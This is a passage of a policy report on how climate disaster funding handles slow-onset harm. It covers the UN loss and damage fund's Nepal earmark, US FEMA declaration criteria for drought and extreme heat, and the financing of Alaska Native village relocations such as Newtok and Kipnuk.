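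However the fund splits its money, most requests will fail because there is too little of it. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) puts the amount set aside for requests at $342 million, about an eighth of what countries had asked for. Both Palmuu and Hong write for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that wants developed countries to pay more. The board negotiated its July decisions in private, so Hong's account of who wanted what relies partly on unnamed sources.

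The UN climate disaster fund took up a sudden disaster in Nepal ahead of requests already in its queue. On 26 August 2026, a flood in Nepal's Trisuli Valley killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and China and did billions of dollars of damage, according to Arasu's *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (2026). Two Nepalese ministers wrote to the fund five days later, according to Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance*. On 22 October, the board held its first extraordinary meeting and earmarked $20 million, the first sum it had set aside for any country, according to AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million aid for Nepal* (2026). The money still needed final approval, as CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) noted, although some reports called it a payout. Nepal put the cost of recovery at $4.7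 billion, more than 200 times the amount earmarked.

The Nepal decision shows that the board can act within two months when a disaster has a clear date and death toll. Countries that answered the ordinary call, which opened in November 2025, will have waited more than a year for the first approvals. The flood also had a slow cause. It began when a mountainside collapsed, and Arasu reported that climate change was a key factor in making that mountainside unstable. In 2012 the UNFCCC secretariat passed on a warning from climate scientists that retreating glaciers and thawing permafrost would destabilise slopes. Nepal could request emergency money once the slope had collapsed, but while the slope was becoming unstable, the country could have applied only for a programme.

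At the climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, several developing countries tried to make such payments routine. An early draft asked the board to consider triggers for rapid payment "after a climate-related extreme event". China wanted a deadline, so that the next disaster would not need another extraordinary meeting. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, reports that the EU objected to "micro-managing" the board and the co-chairs removed the passage. The adopted text only encourages the board to learn from its experience, including the Nepal meeting. Even the draft that developing countries supported considered rapid payment only for extreme events.

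### Has a separate category helped?

The best evidence that the slow-onset category is useful comes from the negotiated texts. Since 2010, governments have named slow-onset events alongside extreme weather in the Cancun decision, the Paris Agreement and the mandate of the loss and damage fund. They have also commissioned two technical papers on these events and set up an expert group. Without a separate category, gradual harm might well have dropped out of negotiations that focus on each year's floods and storms. A country losing land to salinization can now apply to the fund, because its rules cover that kind of loss.

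The argument against the term "slow-onset events" is that it let officials treat slow harm separately and design triggers and quick payments for sudden harm. The 2025 proposal did this openly, and the only money the fund has set aside for a particular country is for a flood.

That is thin evidence, though, because one earmark after one catastrophe is a poor guide to how the fund will treat 176 other requests, and the fund has been slow and short of cash for everyone. PINA's *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action* (2026) reports that Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, who runs the fund, told Pacific leaders in Antalya that it had to go "from being ridiculous to being relevant". The negotiating record also offers no comparison with talks in which governments never created the category, so it can't show whether slow harm would have received more money without it, or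 none. Nor does it show whether approved money reaches the people who lost their land.

The category has probably done more good than harm. The problem is that fast payment is tied to extreme weather, and the fund could loosen this link without changing the Cancun list. Its fast channel relies on triggers, which don't have to be based on storms. A government and the fund could agree that the fund will pay once the salt in a town's wells has stayed above a set level for six months, or once the shoreline has passed a surveyed line. With a similar trigger for drought, nobody would have to decide which of the two definitions drought falls under.

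## US disaster declarations for drought and extreme heat

US disaster law lists drought as a possible "major disaster" and does not mention extreme heat, but the outcomes for the two hazards have been similar. As of 2021, presidents had turned down every state request for a drought declaration since the 1980s. As of September 2025, no president had ever declared a major disaster for heat. The wording of the statute therefore matters less than how officials apply it. They judge a disaster largely by what it costs governments between a start date and an end date, and they defer to the Department of Agriculture on drought.

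### Emergencies and major disasters

The Stafford Act of 1988 is the main federal law on disaster relief. It allows the president to declare either an emergency or a major disaster. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses requests and runs most of the aid.

| | Emergency | Major disaster |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Any occasion when states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe | A natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion of any cause, that does severe enough damage |
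| Aid to governments | Debris removal and protective measures, such as shelters and bottled water | The same, plus permanent repairs to public infrastructure |
| Aid to households | Rare | Money and direct help for needs that people can't meet in other ways |
| Spending limit | $5 million, unless the president finds that more is needed | Whatever Congress has appropriated |

The definition of an emergency fits heat better, because it rests on the need to save lives and requires no damage. But no state or tribe has ever asked for an emergency declaration for heat, according to *Extreme Heat* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. One reason may be the $5 million spending limit. Verchick's *Killer Heat* (2025), a law review article arguing that FEMA should take responsibility for heat, leaves emergency declarations aside because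 that amount would often be too little. That is probably right for a long heatwave in a large state. But when Illinois asked for a major disaster declaration after a heatwave in Chicago in 1995, it had identified only $2.3 million in costs that FEMA might have reimbursed, which is less than the emergency limit.

### How FEMA weighs a request

Local, state and federal officials usually begin by estimating the damage in a joint survey. The governor then writes to the president, affirming that an effective response is beyond what the state and its local governments can manage. FEMA reviews the request and makes a recommendation, and the president decides. Since 2013, leaders of federally recognised tribes have also been able to apply directly. FEMA's criteria apply only to its recommendation, so the president can approve or refuse a request whether or not it meets them.

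When a state requests aid for its public bodies, FEMA starts with the estimated cost of that aid per resident. For disasters that began on or after 1 October 2024, the indicator was $1.89 per resident statewide and $4.72 in a county. FEMA adjusts both figures for inflation every year. A state has to show costs equal to the state figure multiplied by its population, which officials put at about $13.5 million for Arizona, $14 million for Washington State and $54 million for Texas. FEMA also considers insurance, damage concentrated in a few places, earlier spending on prevention, other recent disasters, and help available from other federal programmes.

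A state of 10 million people, for example, needs to show $18.9 million in costs that FEMA can reimburse. A storm that kills nobody but wrecks bridges and water mains that will cost $25 million to repair would meet that threshold. If a heatwave killed 400 people, and the state and its cities spent $4 million on cooling centres, bottled water and extra medical staff, the state would fall almost $15 million short. The total would be much the same if the heatwave killed 800 people, because a death adds very little to reimbursable costs.

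When FEMA considers aid to households, it looks at the number of dead and injured, along with unemployment and the age and income of the people affected. But the two main factors are the state's financial capacity and uninsured losses of homes and belongings, and heat destroys few homes.

Every major disaster declaration also needs an incident period with a start and an end date. Household aid generally covers only losses from damage that occurred between those dates. Arizona officials told GAO that their heat lasts for months, which makes a declaration hard to obtain. Damage to infrastructure may not be apparent until weeks or months after a heatwave, and health officials may need a year or more to count the deaths. In Seattle and the surrounding county, by contrast, a heatwave usually lasts a few days, so it may be over before FEMA or a neighbouring state can deliver generators and air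 conditioners.

The Congressional Research Service describes the same difficulty for slow hazards in general, noting that the declaration procedures "do not easily align with slow-onset, chronic, or linked disasters". It gives the example of homes lost to coastal erosion. The Alaska village of Newtok sought a declaration for this kind of loss and was turned down in January 2017.

### Drought

New Jersey was the last state to receive a presidential declaration for drought or water shortage, in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's (CRS) *Emergency Water Assistance During Drought* (2014). Presidents have refused later requests "generally in deference to USDA [Department of Agriculture] authorities", according to CRS's *Drought Response and Preparedness* (2021). By 2014 this practice had lasted three decades, and FEMA had no regulations or guidance suited to a prolonged drought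 rather than a single incident, so a governor considering a request had no recent example to follow and no way of knowing what would succeed.

The Department of Agriculture has its own declaration, in which the secretary of agriculture designates a county as a disaster area. Drought has a fast track based on the US Drought Monitor, a weekly map that two federal agencies and the National Drought Mitigation Center produce together. A county qualifies once it has been in severe drought for eight consecutive weeks, or as soon as the map shows any worse level. Nobody has to estimate uninsured costs or prove that the state can't cope.

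The fast track is an index trigger, and it avoids the main difficulties of a Stafford Act request. The eight-week requirement establishes that the drought has lasted, while the rule for worse levels lets a county that dries out quickly qualify sooner. Designation makes farmers eligible for several of the department's programmes, and it may also allow the Small Business Administration to lend to small businesses that depend on farming or water. It doesn't provide the wider aid that would follow a major disaster declaration, and it does little for a town whose wells are failing.

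Other federal programmes help towns with water, but in 2014 each had limits that left some towns out. The Department of Agriculture's rural water programmes were for communities of fewer than 10,000 people. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams in the West, could drill wells or arrange water purchases in 17 western states and Hawaii, and had $0.5 million for drought relief that year. The Army Corps of Engineers could truck in drinking water once a state had run out of options and public health was at risk, though it had mostly done so for tribes.

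A town of 15,000 people in Georgia would have been too large to get help from the Department of Agriculture and too far east to get it from the Bureau of Reclamation. It could have asked only the Army Corps of Engineers, and only at the last moment. Congress had filled this gap once, during the western drought of 1976–1977, when it gave another agency $175 million for water projects in places with more than 10,000 people, but by 2014 no comparable programme existed.

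Deferring to the Department of Agriculture makes sense for crops, which account for much of the damage that droughts do. Under its criteria, FEMA can also consider help from other agencies. Deferring is harder to defend for household water. In February 2014, with much of California in extreme or exceptional drought, the president sped up existing programmes and moved $3 million into emergency water grants for the state's small rural communities, but made no Stafford Act declaration. A farmer and a town resident in the same county who had both lost their water to the drought could therefore have very different claims on federal help.

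### The heat requests

Governors have asked for a major disaster declaration for heat three or four times, depending on whether one counts California's request in 2022.

| Request | Deaths | Why FEMA advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, 1980 (two requests, for heat and drought) | About 400 in 18 days | The state had not shown enough severity and magnitude |
| Illinois, 1995 | More than 450 in the request, more than 700 by later estimates | The same. Eligible costs were $2.3 million |
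| California, 2022 (heat and wildfires) | 395 in ten days, by the state's estimate | The same. FEMA also treated it as a request about wildfires |

In 1995 FEMA had no formal cost indicator but was informally using $1 per resident. GAO calculates that Illinois's $2.3 million came to about 20 cents per resident, a fifth of that amount. With nearly 12 million residents, Illinois would have needed about $26,000 in reimbursable costs for each death in its request to reach the indicator, but it had about $5,000.

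Four requests in more than 40 years are too few to give a meaningful refusal rate. They probably also understate demand. Officials in two of the three states GAO studied said they hadn't applied after recent heatwaves because infrastructure damage was too small to meet the threshold. One tribe thought an application would take too much work and planned to join its state's request instead. The record therefore can't show how many heatwaves would have qualified if governors had applied more often.

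It also contains FEMA's reasons, not the president's. Conversations between the president and senior advisers are usually confidential, and a refusal letter citing "severity and magnitude" could reflect the arithmetic, the budget or politics.

### California, September 2022

The latest and best-documented request came from California. From 31 August 2022, a mass of hot air known as a heat dome stayed over the state, and wildfires burned in six counties. On 26 October, Governor Gavin Newsom asked President Biden to declare a major disaster, arguing that the heat dome had made the fires much worse. FEMA rejected the request and, in 2023, the state's appeal.

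FEMA later told congressional researchers that it did not consider this a heat request, because fires had caused the damage the state wanted help with. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Declarations for Extreme Heat* (2024), FEMA also said that its precedent was to evaluate "discrete events and impacts, not seasonal or general atmospheric conditions". GAO reports that all the damage information from the joint survey concerned the wildfires, and that nobody presented or evaluated any effects of the heat.

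California had about 39.5 million residents. At the 2024 rate of $1.89 each, it would have had to show about $75 million in eligible costs, and somewhat less at the lower 2022 rate. Verchick says that Newsom's damage estimate was far higher than the figure FEMA settled on. Both figures were for the cost of fires. There was no cost figure for the heat to compare with the threshold, even though the state later estimated that 395 people had died in ten days.

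*Impacts of extreme heat to California's people, infrastructure, and economy* (California Department of Insurance, 2024) puts the heat's total cost at $3,186 million (about $3.2 billion). That is about $80 per resident, more than 40 times the indicator. Verchick's *Killer Heat* draws on this report but mistakenly gives the loss as $3.168 million, or 8 cents per resident, which would make FEMA's decision look obvious.

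However, almost none of the $3.2 billion would have counted towards the threshold. The California Department of Insurance's *Impacts of Extreme Heat*, a summary of the same study, explains that up to $2.2 billion per heatwave is a value placed on deaths. The analysts valued each death at $11.2 million, a standard estimate based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. The September 2022 heatwave also cost more than $600 million in lost output and wages, and $230 million in power cuts. Businesses and workers bore most of these losses, but the indicator measures the cost of aid to public bodies.

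Public costs were probably much smaller. Across the seven heatwaves in the study, damage and delays on roads and railways cost at most $35 million per event, about half of California's threshold. That figure includes travellers' lost time, which FEMA wouldn't reimburse. California might therefore have failed the cost test even if it had submitted a full account of the heatwave, although the study did not estimate what state and local governments spent responding to the heat. A better survey would help states near the threshold, but on these figures it wouldn't have raised California's documented costs enough to meet it.

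The death toll is less certain than it might appear from the refusal letters. The California Department of Insurance attributes nearly 200 deaths to the heat over 14 days, about half the 395 in the state's other assessment, which covered ten days. As in Somalia, the estimate depends on the method. If FEMA gave deaths more weight, it would need to decide which kind of estimate to accept and how long to wait for it.

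### Does the law already allow a heat declaration?

Verchick argues that the president could already declare a major disaster for heat. The Stafford Act covers "any natural catastrophe" and then gives a list that begins "including any hurricane, tornado, storm". Lawyers ordinarily read "including" as introducing examples, and Congress could have written "consisting of" if it had wanted a closed list. A dictionary from 1987, the year before the Act, defined a catastrophe as "a sudden and widespread disaster", and a heat wave that kills hundreds of people within days seems to meet that definition. Congress also listed loss of life and human suffering before property damage in its reasons for the law.

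The dictionary definition fits heatwaves better than slow-onset hazards such as drought, which are not sudden. Congress covered drought by naming it in the statute. The textual argument for covering sea-level rise or a whole summer of heat is weaker.

The dispute over heat declarations is mostly about the criteria, since FEMA accepts that the Stafford Act already allows such declarations. Deanne Criswell, then FEMA's head, told Congress in September 2023 that the Act did not need amending and that the agency would consider a heat request if the response exceeded state and local capacity. FEMA officials later told GAO the same. But a senior official added that the agency was unlikely to recommend a heat declaration except in extraordinary circumstances, because heat had done little damage to infrastructure and had not yet overwhelmed a state.

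On those criteria, Verchick offers two precedents. One is the snowstorm, for which FEMA asks whether the snowfall was at or near a record and whether it overwhelmed the state. If so, the agency pays for ploughing, sanding, rescue and shelter, even if no buildings were damaged. FEMA could treat a record heatwave the same way and pay for cooling centres. The comparison works well for the type of aid but less well for cost, since clearing a whole state's roads is expensive and opening libraries as cooling centres is fairly cheap.

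The other precedent is COVID-19. In 2020 President Trump approved 57 major disaster declarations for the pandemic, covering every state, five territories, Washington, D.C., and the Seminole Tribe of Florida. The Act doesn't mention pandemics, and the virus damaged no property. Although the UN glossary lists epidemics among slow-onset disasters, FEMA gave this one a start date of 20 January 2020 and an end date of 11 May 2023. The case shows that a declaration requires neither property damage nor a short event.

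The COVID-19 declarations don't show that extreme heat would qualify, because the pandemic was also extremely expensive for governments. FEMA has spent more than $109 billion on it, or about $330 per US resident, while Illinois could document only 20 cents per resident for its 1995 heat wave. States were paying for testing, protective equipment and temporary medical care on a scale that none could sustain alone. The declarations are consistent with FEMA giving more weight to cost and overwhelmed governments than to speed of onset.

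The federal government also refuses some requests for storm aid, in full or in part. FEMA's *Preliminary Damage Assessment Reports*, the agency's index of its damage surveys, includes among its 2025 entries a severe winter storm in Kentucky for which FEMA rejected the state's appeal. After storms in December 2025 caused more than $15.4 million in eligible damage in Oregon, the federal government withheld the money for preventing future damage, according to the State of Oregon. At the 2024 rate, Oregon's threshold would have been about $8 million. A state may therefore not receive all the aid it requests, even when a disaster is sudden and the damage exceeds the threshold. Still, presidents approve many storm requests and have never approved one for heat.

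Courts are unlikely to block a heat declaration or to compel one. Verchick expects that a state trying to block a declaration would struggle to prove that it had been injured, and that a state challenging a refusal would struggle to overcome the president's wide discretion. That discretion also protects a declaration from legal challenge.

### Cost, expertise and ordinary summers

Some objections to heat declarations are practical. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service noted that FEMA was already short of staff, that agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention know more about heat, and that, apart from COVID-19, FEMA has rarely led the response to a threat that is mainly to health. Critics also worry about the cost. Grace Wickerson, a policy manager at the Federation of American Scientists, told reporters that there was "a fear of opening that door" and discovering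 how much need there would be.

Verchick replies that Congress found the money for COVID-19, and that people facing similar risks deserve similar treatment whether the threat is heat or a flood. The fairness argument is persuasive, but the funding argument is less so because Congress could regard the pandemic as exceptional, whereas heat returns every summer.

Verchick acknowledges the difficult question of when a hardship stops being a disaster and becomes normal. By one projection, parts of the southern United States will have extreme heat for a third of the year by 2050. FEMA's phrase "seasonal or general atmospheric conditions" is a poor answer because hurricanes are seasonal too, but the agency still needs some way to distinguish exceptional heat from ordinary summer heat.

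An index could determine when extreme heat warrants a disaster declaration. Verchick suggests one that compares temperatures with the historical record and accounts for a government's ability to respond. In its study, the California Department of Insurance identified heatwaves with an index that combines heat and humidity and compares them with local norms. Between 2013 and 2022, more than 100 spells of several days in California met the definition. If a president had declared a disaster for each, one state would have received about ten declarations a year, so a usable trigger would need a much higher threshold.

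Comparing heat with local norms also favours places where heat is unusual. Death Valley, one of the hottest places in the state, was part of only one of the study's seven heatwaves because its normal summers are so hot. The dry south-east so rarely met the main definition that the analysts had to choose one event with a different index to include it. Arizona could face the same problem on a larger scale. From 2018 to 2024 it had 2,682 heat-related deaths and the highest rate of any state, and officials there describe the heat as chronic. A trigger based on record heat might provide aid to Seattle after one unusually hot week but none to Phoenix, although far more people die from heat in Arizona.

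### Help without a heat declaration

FEMA does pay for some heat relief after other disasters. In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl cut the power in Houston, and hot weather followed. FEMA helped distribute several million litres of water, and Texas officials expected it to reimburse the cost of cooling centres. If the heat had come without a hurricane, local governments would have paid for the centres.

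Money for prevention also depends on other disasters. After a declaration, a state can apply for mitigation grants and use them against any hazard in its plan, including heat. States that have had many hurricanes or floods therefore get more chances to prepare for heat than hot, dry states. Nevada received three major disaster declarations between 2011 and 2024, while California received 25. FEMA also ran a competitive grant programme that didn't require a recent disaster, but GAO found that less than 1% of the programme's 1,235 projects from 2020 to 2023 were mainly about heat. FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending the programme, then said it was still deciding whether to end or revise it. In August 2025, FEMA also stopped funding building retrofits mainly intended to protect against extreme temperatures.

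GAO made four recommendations in September 2025. FEMA agreed to gather evidence on the benefits of heat projects, publish examples of successful ones, and evaluate its own role in heat. It refused to set a timetable for adding heat projects to the tool applicants use to show that a project is worth its cost. FEMA staff had already found that the agency's tools for deciding on declarations were not adapted to "the slow-onset nature of extreme heat". FEMA's commitment to evaluate its role may not lead to much, particularly as the administration was then considering how far to shrink the agency.

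### Proposals to change the rules

In June 2024 a coalition of environmental groups, trade unions and health workers petitioned FEMA to add extreme heat and wildfire smoke to its definition of a major disaster. Some members of Congress have introduced bills to add heat to the Act. Either change would probably encourage governors to apply, and might lead FEMA to write guidance for them. But drought has long been listed, with little effect. Unless FEMA also changed how it counts costs, a state with hundreds of deaths and $2 million in documented costs would still be far below the indicator.

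The Heat Management Assistance Grant Act, a House bill of 2024, would have amended the Stafford Act to pay for emergency protective measures during heatwaves and created a separate grant programme. State and local governments would have applied with an estimate, based on previous heatwaves, of the lives and revenue they might lose. This would have let them ask for help before deaths occurred, without waiting for a survey of damaged infrastructure. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the Stafford Act still did not mention heat when GAO reported in September 2025.

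## Case histories of eroding Alaska Native villages

Newtok, a Yup'ik village in western Alaska, asked for a major disaster declaration because a river was eroding it year after year. President Obama refused in January 2017. The village moved anyway, to a new site called Mertarvik, with money from many separate programmes. *Alaska Native villages have few options and little US help* (Bohrer and Aoun Angueira, 2025) puts the estimated cost of moving about 300 people nine miles at $160 million. Kipnuk, another Yup'ik village in the region, received a declaration in January 2025 for a three-day flood. A village can get money for repairs and temporary housing fairly quickly after a storm with a specific date, but Kipnuk has not yet obtained a new site this way.

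### How Newtok lost its land

Most Alaska Native groups moved with the seasons until some time in the past century. Many settled because Congress required their children to attend schools that the Bureau of Indian Affairs built along coasts and rivers, as Tidler (2025) explains in *Feed It to the Ocean*, a law review article on the infrastructure that relocating villages leave behind. Newtok's people settled at their site around 1950 because it was as far up the Ninglick River as the bureau would take a barge of school building materials. A shifting riverbank matters far more to a village with a school, a clinic and an airstrip than to people who camp beside it for one season a year.

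The river has eroded more than 4,000 feet of land since then, at up to 100 feet a year. By 2017 the erosion had reached the sewage disposal site, the landfill, the barge landing and the boat dock. Consultants had advised in 1984 that moving the village would probably cost less than trying to hold back the river. In 1987 the village spent $750,000 on sandbag defences, which failed to slow the erosion.

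Newtok's tribe began a serious search for a new site in 1994 and chose Mertarvik, across the water on Nelson Island. The land lay within a federal wildlife refuge, so the village needed a land exchange with the Department of the Interior, which Congress authorised in 2003. According to American Indian magazine's *Threatened Native Alaska Villages*, federal permission to build there took eight years. In 2006 village, state and federal representatives formed a planning group, and work at Mertarvik started with a barge landing. Federal auditors judged in GAO's *Alaska Native Villages* (2009) that Newtok had made the most progress of the 12 villages then exploring a move. The first large group of residents left ten years later.

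### The refusal

Newtok's leaders based their request for a disaster declaration on erosion and thawing permafrost, which they expected to destroy the village within three years, according to Alaska Public Media's *Obama denies Newtok’s request for disaster declaration*. They listed damage from several past years and the damage they expected in the next three. An engineering report put average land loss at 70 feet a year. Romy Cadiente, the village's relocation coordinator, thought a declaration was the best chance of getting the tens of millions of dollars the village needed.

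FEMA's regional administrator phoned Cadiente with the refusal on 18 January 2017. Erin Ward, a FEMA spokesperson, told reporters that a major disaster declaration was "not appropriate to address the situation" and that the request did not fit the Stafford Act. FEMA does not explain why a president denies a request, so Ward did not name the requirement Newtok had failed to meet.

The most likely obstacle is that presidents usually declare disasters for a single event, and Newtok could not point to one. Some of the loss was also still to come, and FEMA mainly pays to repair damage that has already happened. Mike Walleri, the village's attorney, complained that Newtok would have to wait until the river destroyed the homes. An emergency declaration usually allows $5 million, which would have paid for only a small part of the move.

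### Usteq

The Yup'ik word *usteq* translates roughly as "surface caves in". GAO's *Alaska Native Issues* (2022), a review of federal help for threatened villages, uses it for the collapse that follows when erosion, flooding and thawing permafrost act together.

Permafrost is ground that stays frozen all year, and the ice in it binds the soil. The climate scientist John Walsh told Bohrer and Aoun Angueira that waves bounce off a frozen bank like water off a concrete wall. Once river or sea water thaws the ice, the soil loosens and washes away, and the ground drops in large blocks. A village can lose tens of feet in one night. Storm waves also do more damage than they used to, because there is less sea ice to keep them off the shore.

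Usteq is both a slow-onset and a sudden-onset hazard. Thaw may weaken a bank for years before a storm brings it down in hours. FEMA can date the storm and pay for damage that occurred during it, but the incident period excludes the preceding years of thaw.

Agencies that assess one hazard at a time also tend to underestimate the combined threat. In March 2009 the Army Corps of Engineers finished a study of erosion in Alaska's villages that did not assess flooding, and GAO suggested that Congress order a flood study. Ten years later the Denali Commission, a federal agency that funds infrastructure in rural Alaska, assessed erosion, flooding and permafrost thaw, but it scored and ranked villages separately for each hazard. A village could rank in the middle on all three lists and still be in more danger than a neighbour with one severe problem. More than a third of the villages that GAO describes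 as highly threatened face more than one of these hazards.

Aid is also split among agencies. The Denali Commission, FEMA and the departments of housing and agriculture all have programmes that might move a house that stands too close to the bank. Other agencies may have to supply water, roads and power at the new site, and the family can't live there until they do.

### Paying for Mertarvik

Newtok also raised its money piecemeal. Congress gave the Denali Commission about $25 million to start the move. A former manager at the commission told Tidler that this was a fraction of the total but enough to get some people out. The commission finished the environmental review in 2018, and 120 residents moved the next year.

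The others stayed behind, so a village of a few hundred people had to keep two sites running. By 2023 Mertarvik had 28 homes, a runway, a power plant and a temporary school and clinic, and it needed 49 more homes. In the old village, every power pole was leaning, and the lines hung so low that residents ducked under them, according to Alaska Public Media's *Inequitable and inefficient new report criticizes feds climate change response system* (2024). The water plant was at serious risk of freezing that winter.

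FEMA announced nearly $6.8 million to buy 36 homes in Newtok, about $188,000 a home, so that families could move. The Interior Department also chose the village to receive $25 million from a new relocation programme.

The $160 million total is more than $530,000 per resident. Tidler's figure, which includes inflation and a new airport, is about $243 million in 2024 dollars, roughly twice the Denali Commission's early estimate of $120 million. Neither total covers cleaning up the old site, because the commission's project did not include a full cleanup plan.

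Federal officials can fairly argue that disaster law was unsuited to Newtok's needs. FEMA's repair money is meant to restore what a disaster damaged, but Newtok needed a new town before the old one was gone. Other federal programmes paid for much of the new town. The Interior Department's 2022 programme committed $115 million to 11 tribes, including $25 million for Napakiak, a village on the Kuskokwim River that expects to lose most of its infrastructure by 2030.

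The other programmes have not been dependable, which weakens that argument. The Interior programme began 28 years after Newtok started looking for land, and its money came from two special acts of Congress. In 2009 GAO suggested that Congress put one federal body in charge of village relocation. President Obama made the Denali Commission the lead coordinator for climate resilience in Alaska's villages in 2015, but GAO found in 2022 that agencies still did not coordinate systematically across the state. In 2025 no federal agency was responsible for coordinating relocation.

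### Rules that hold a village in place

A village that announces a move can lose its eligibility for new infrastructure at the old site. Government policies can also limit spending at the new site while few people live there. The Alaska Native Tribal Health Consortium, a non-profit health organisation, described both problems in its 2024 report on the unmet needs of threatened villages.

Each rule makes sense on its own, since an agency doesn't want to build a clinic that will be in the river in ten years or a school in a place without children. But together the rules leave families choosing between a village whose water plant is failing and one that has no water plant yet. Newtok's residents faced a choice like this while the community was split between two sites, from 2019 until the move ended, although the reports on its failing power and water don't establish that these rules caused the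 failures.

Many grants also require the recipient to pay a share. If Newtok had funded its whole move through a programme with a 25% local share, the village would have owed $40 million, or about $133,000 per resident. GAO found in 2022 that all 20 programmes it examined had at least one feature, such as a cost share, that could keep villages out. In 2009 it had found that 64 villages could not get housing department block grants. They were unincorporated and lay in the large part of Alaska with no county-level government, so federal law did not count them as local governments.

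Almost all the land in Nunapitchuk, a village of about 620 people, is sinking as the permafrost thaws, and residents want to move about a mile uphill. *Losing to the Mud* (Campbell, 2026), which draws on a freedom of information request, reports that in 2018 tribal leaders warned the Army Corps of Engineers that the village might become uninhabitable and asked for help finding a safer place. They couldn't afford the share of the cost that the Corps required. The Corps produced no records of any relocation planning in response, though missing records don't prove that no planning took place. By November 2026, the village had chosen a site and documented why it was safer, but it had not moved.

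Relocation can be held up by the lack of an agreed site as well as by a lack of money. Residents of Shishmaref, on Alaska's north-west coast, voted to leave in 2002 and again in 2016. Grist's *Alaska Native village votes to relocate* reported that by the second vote the Interior Department had $8 million for all tribes seeking to move, while moving Shishmaref alone would cost an estimated $200 million. GAO had reported in 2009 that the village and government officials had yet to agree on a site that was safe, sustainable and suitable for hunting and fishing.

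### Storms that open the funds

In 2009 GAO found that villages often failed to qualify for FEMA's preparedness and recovery programmes, generally because they lacked an approved mitigation plan or a federal disaster declaration. Grants from FEMA's main mitigation programme become available only after a major disaster declaration, so a sudden disaster can make measures against a gradual hazard such as erosion eligible for funding.

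The $6.8 million for Newtok's 36 homes, for example, came from that programme. About six years earlier, FEMA had advised that a declaration was unsuitable for the village's erosion. In September 2022, the remains of Typhoon Merbok left less than 30 feet between the river and Newtok's school, its only emergency shelter. That was about five months of erosion at the average rate of 70 feet a year. FEMA cited Merbok's damage when it announced the funding, but did not name the declaration that had released the money.

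Heavy rain, wind and tides flooded the village of Kipnuk from 16 to 18 August 2024. Water entered homes and carried off boardwalks. Rayna Paul, the tribe's environmental director, gathered photographs of the damage, and the tribe applied directly to FEMA instead of going through the state. FEMA's *President Joseph R. Biden, Jr. Approves Major Disaster Declaration* (2025) lists funding for emergency work, repairs and mitigation across the village. The three-day flood made Kipnuk eligible for this funding, which years of riverbank erosion alone could not have done.

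FEMA had also made such requests easier for tribes in December 2024 by cutting the minimum damage required from $250,000 to $100,000, according to Alaska Public Media's *Following flood, Kipnuk becomes second Alaska tribe to ever receive federal disaster*. Natalie Shaver, a regional spokesperson, said FEMA wanted to understand better how its programmes did or didn't work for tribes.

A separate $20 million grant from the Environmental Protection Agency would have paid to stabilise Kipnuk's eroding riverbank. The Trump administration cancelled it in 2025, according to OPB's *Crews are working to fix Alaska Native villages devastated by flooding* (2025). A few months later, on 11 and 12 October, the remains of Typhoon Halong struck. The planned riverbank wall would probably not have been finished by then, and a wall built against erosion might not have kept out a storm surge.

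Halong destroyed an estimated 90% of Kipnuk's homes and devastated neighbouring Kwigillingok. The storm killed at least three people across the region and forced about 1,500 to leave. President Trump signed a major disaster declaration for Alaska on 22 October, ten days after the storm, according to Thompson's *News of Disaster Declaration Brings Hope to Thousands of Alaskan Natives* (2025). By June 2026 FEMA had approved $47 million for individuals and households and more than $5 million in grants for public bodies, according to Alaska Beacon's *Trump administration denies Alaska’s request for larger cost share*.

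### Who pays after Halong

Governor Mike Dunleavy had said that the federal government would cover all costs for the first 90 days. FEMA refused to do so in December 2025, and on 31 May 2026 it refused the state's appeal for a 90% federal share. The federal government therefore pays the usual 75% and the state 25%.

The appeal concerned emergency work and debris removal, which the state said had cost $20 million in the first weeks, according to KTOO's *FEMA denies request to cover 90 percent of initial Halong disaster relief* (2026). Paying 25% of that instead of 10% would cost the state another $3 million. In February, FEMA assessed the whole recovery at $125 million, a quarter of which is about $31 million. State officials expect to cover the state's share because the legislature has brought the state's disaster fund to nearly $73 million, though that money also has to cover other disasters.

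Kipnuk's tribe received a second declaration of its own on 29 May 2026, for Halong. KYUK's *FEMA approves tribal disaster declaration for Kipnuk* (2026) explains that FEMA automatically recommends a 98% federal share for a tribe once public assistance passes $200,000. On $10 million of repairs, the tribe would owe the remaining 2%, or $200,000. Under the state's declaration, Alaska would normally pay the non-federal share, so the tribe's own declaration could cost it more despite the higher federal share. Tribal leaders had not decided which declaration to use.

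Neither declaration provides a way to move the village. In November 2025 Bohrer and Aoun Angueira reported that President Trump had stopped approving the mitigation money that usually accompanies a declaration. The following June, FEMA (2026) still listed mitigation for Kipnuk as under review. The administration had also halted billions of dollars in unpaid grants in April 2025, before FEMA awards for relocation projects had reached Newtok and Kwigillingok. The Interior Department said its own new grants were under review to improve accountability for spending. A disaster declaration after a storm is therefore no longer a reliable way to get money for gradual land loss.

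Kwigillingok had been trying to move long before Halong. In the 1960s, some residents, tired of tidal floods, founded another village about ten miles away. Woodwell Climate's *Kwigillingok Convening Report* (2023) records that permafrost thaw threatened five homes housing 27 people, that these homes needed to be moved immediately, and that the tribe wanted to relocate the whole village. Kipnuk had planned to protect its existing site. After the storm, both villages voted to leave, Kipnuk with 92% of voting members in favor.

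Kipnuk residents also had to vote quickly to use the available recovery money and the short building season, according to Sheryl Musgrove, whose legal organisation advises both villages (KTOO, *One phone call at a time, Kipnuk residents vote*, 2026). They were choosing a permanent home four months after losing their previous one, while scattered among other towns.

*A Year After Floodwaters Swept Away an Alaskan Native Village* (Loginova, 2026) reported that efforts to rebuild Kwigillingok and to relocate it had both stalled by October 2026. FEMA was helping nearly 200 households from the region with rent, but that aid was due to end in April 2027 unless the state won an extension. In August 2026, Kwigillingok's tribe told the US Supreme Court that oil companies should pay for the relocation, according to *Who pays when a remote Alaska village can no longer stay?* (Alaska Beacon, 2026).

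### From a few villages to the whole state

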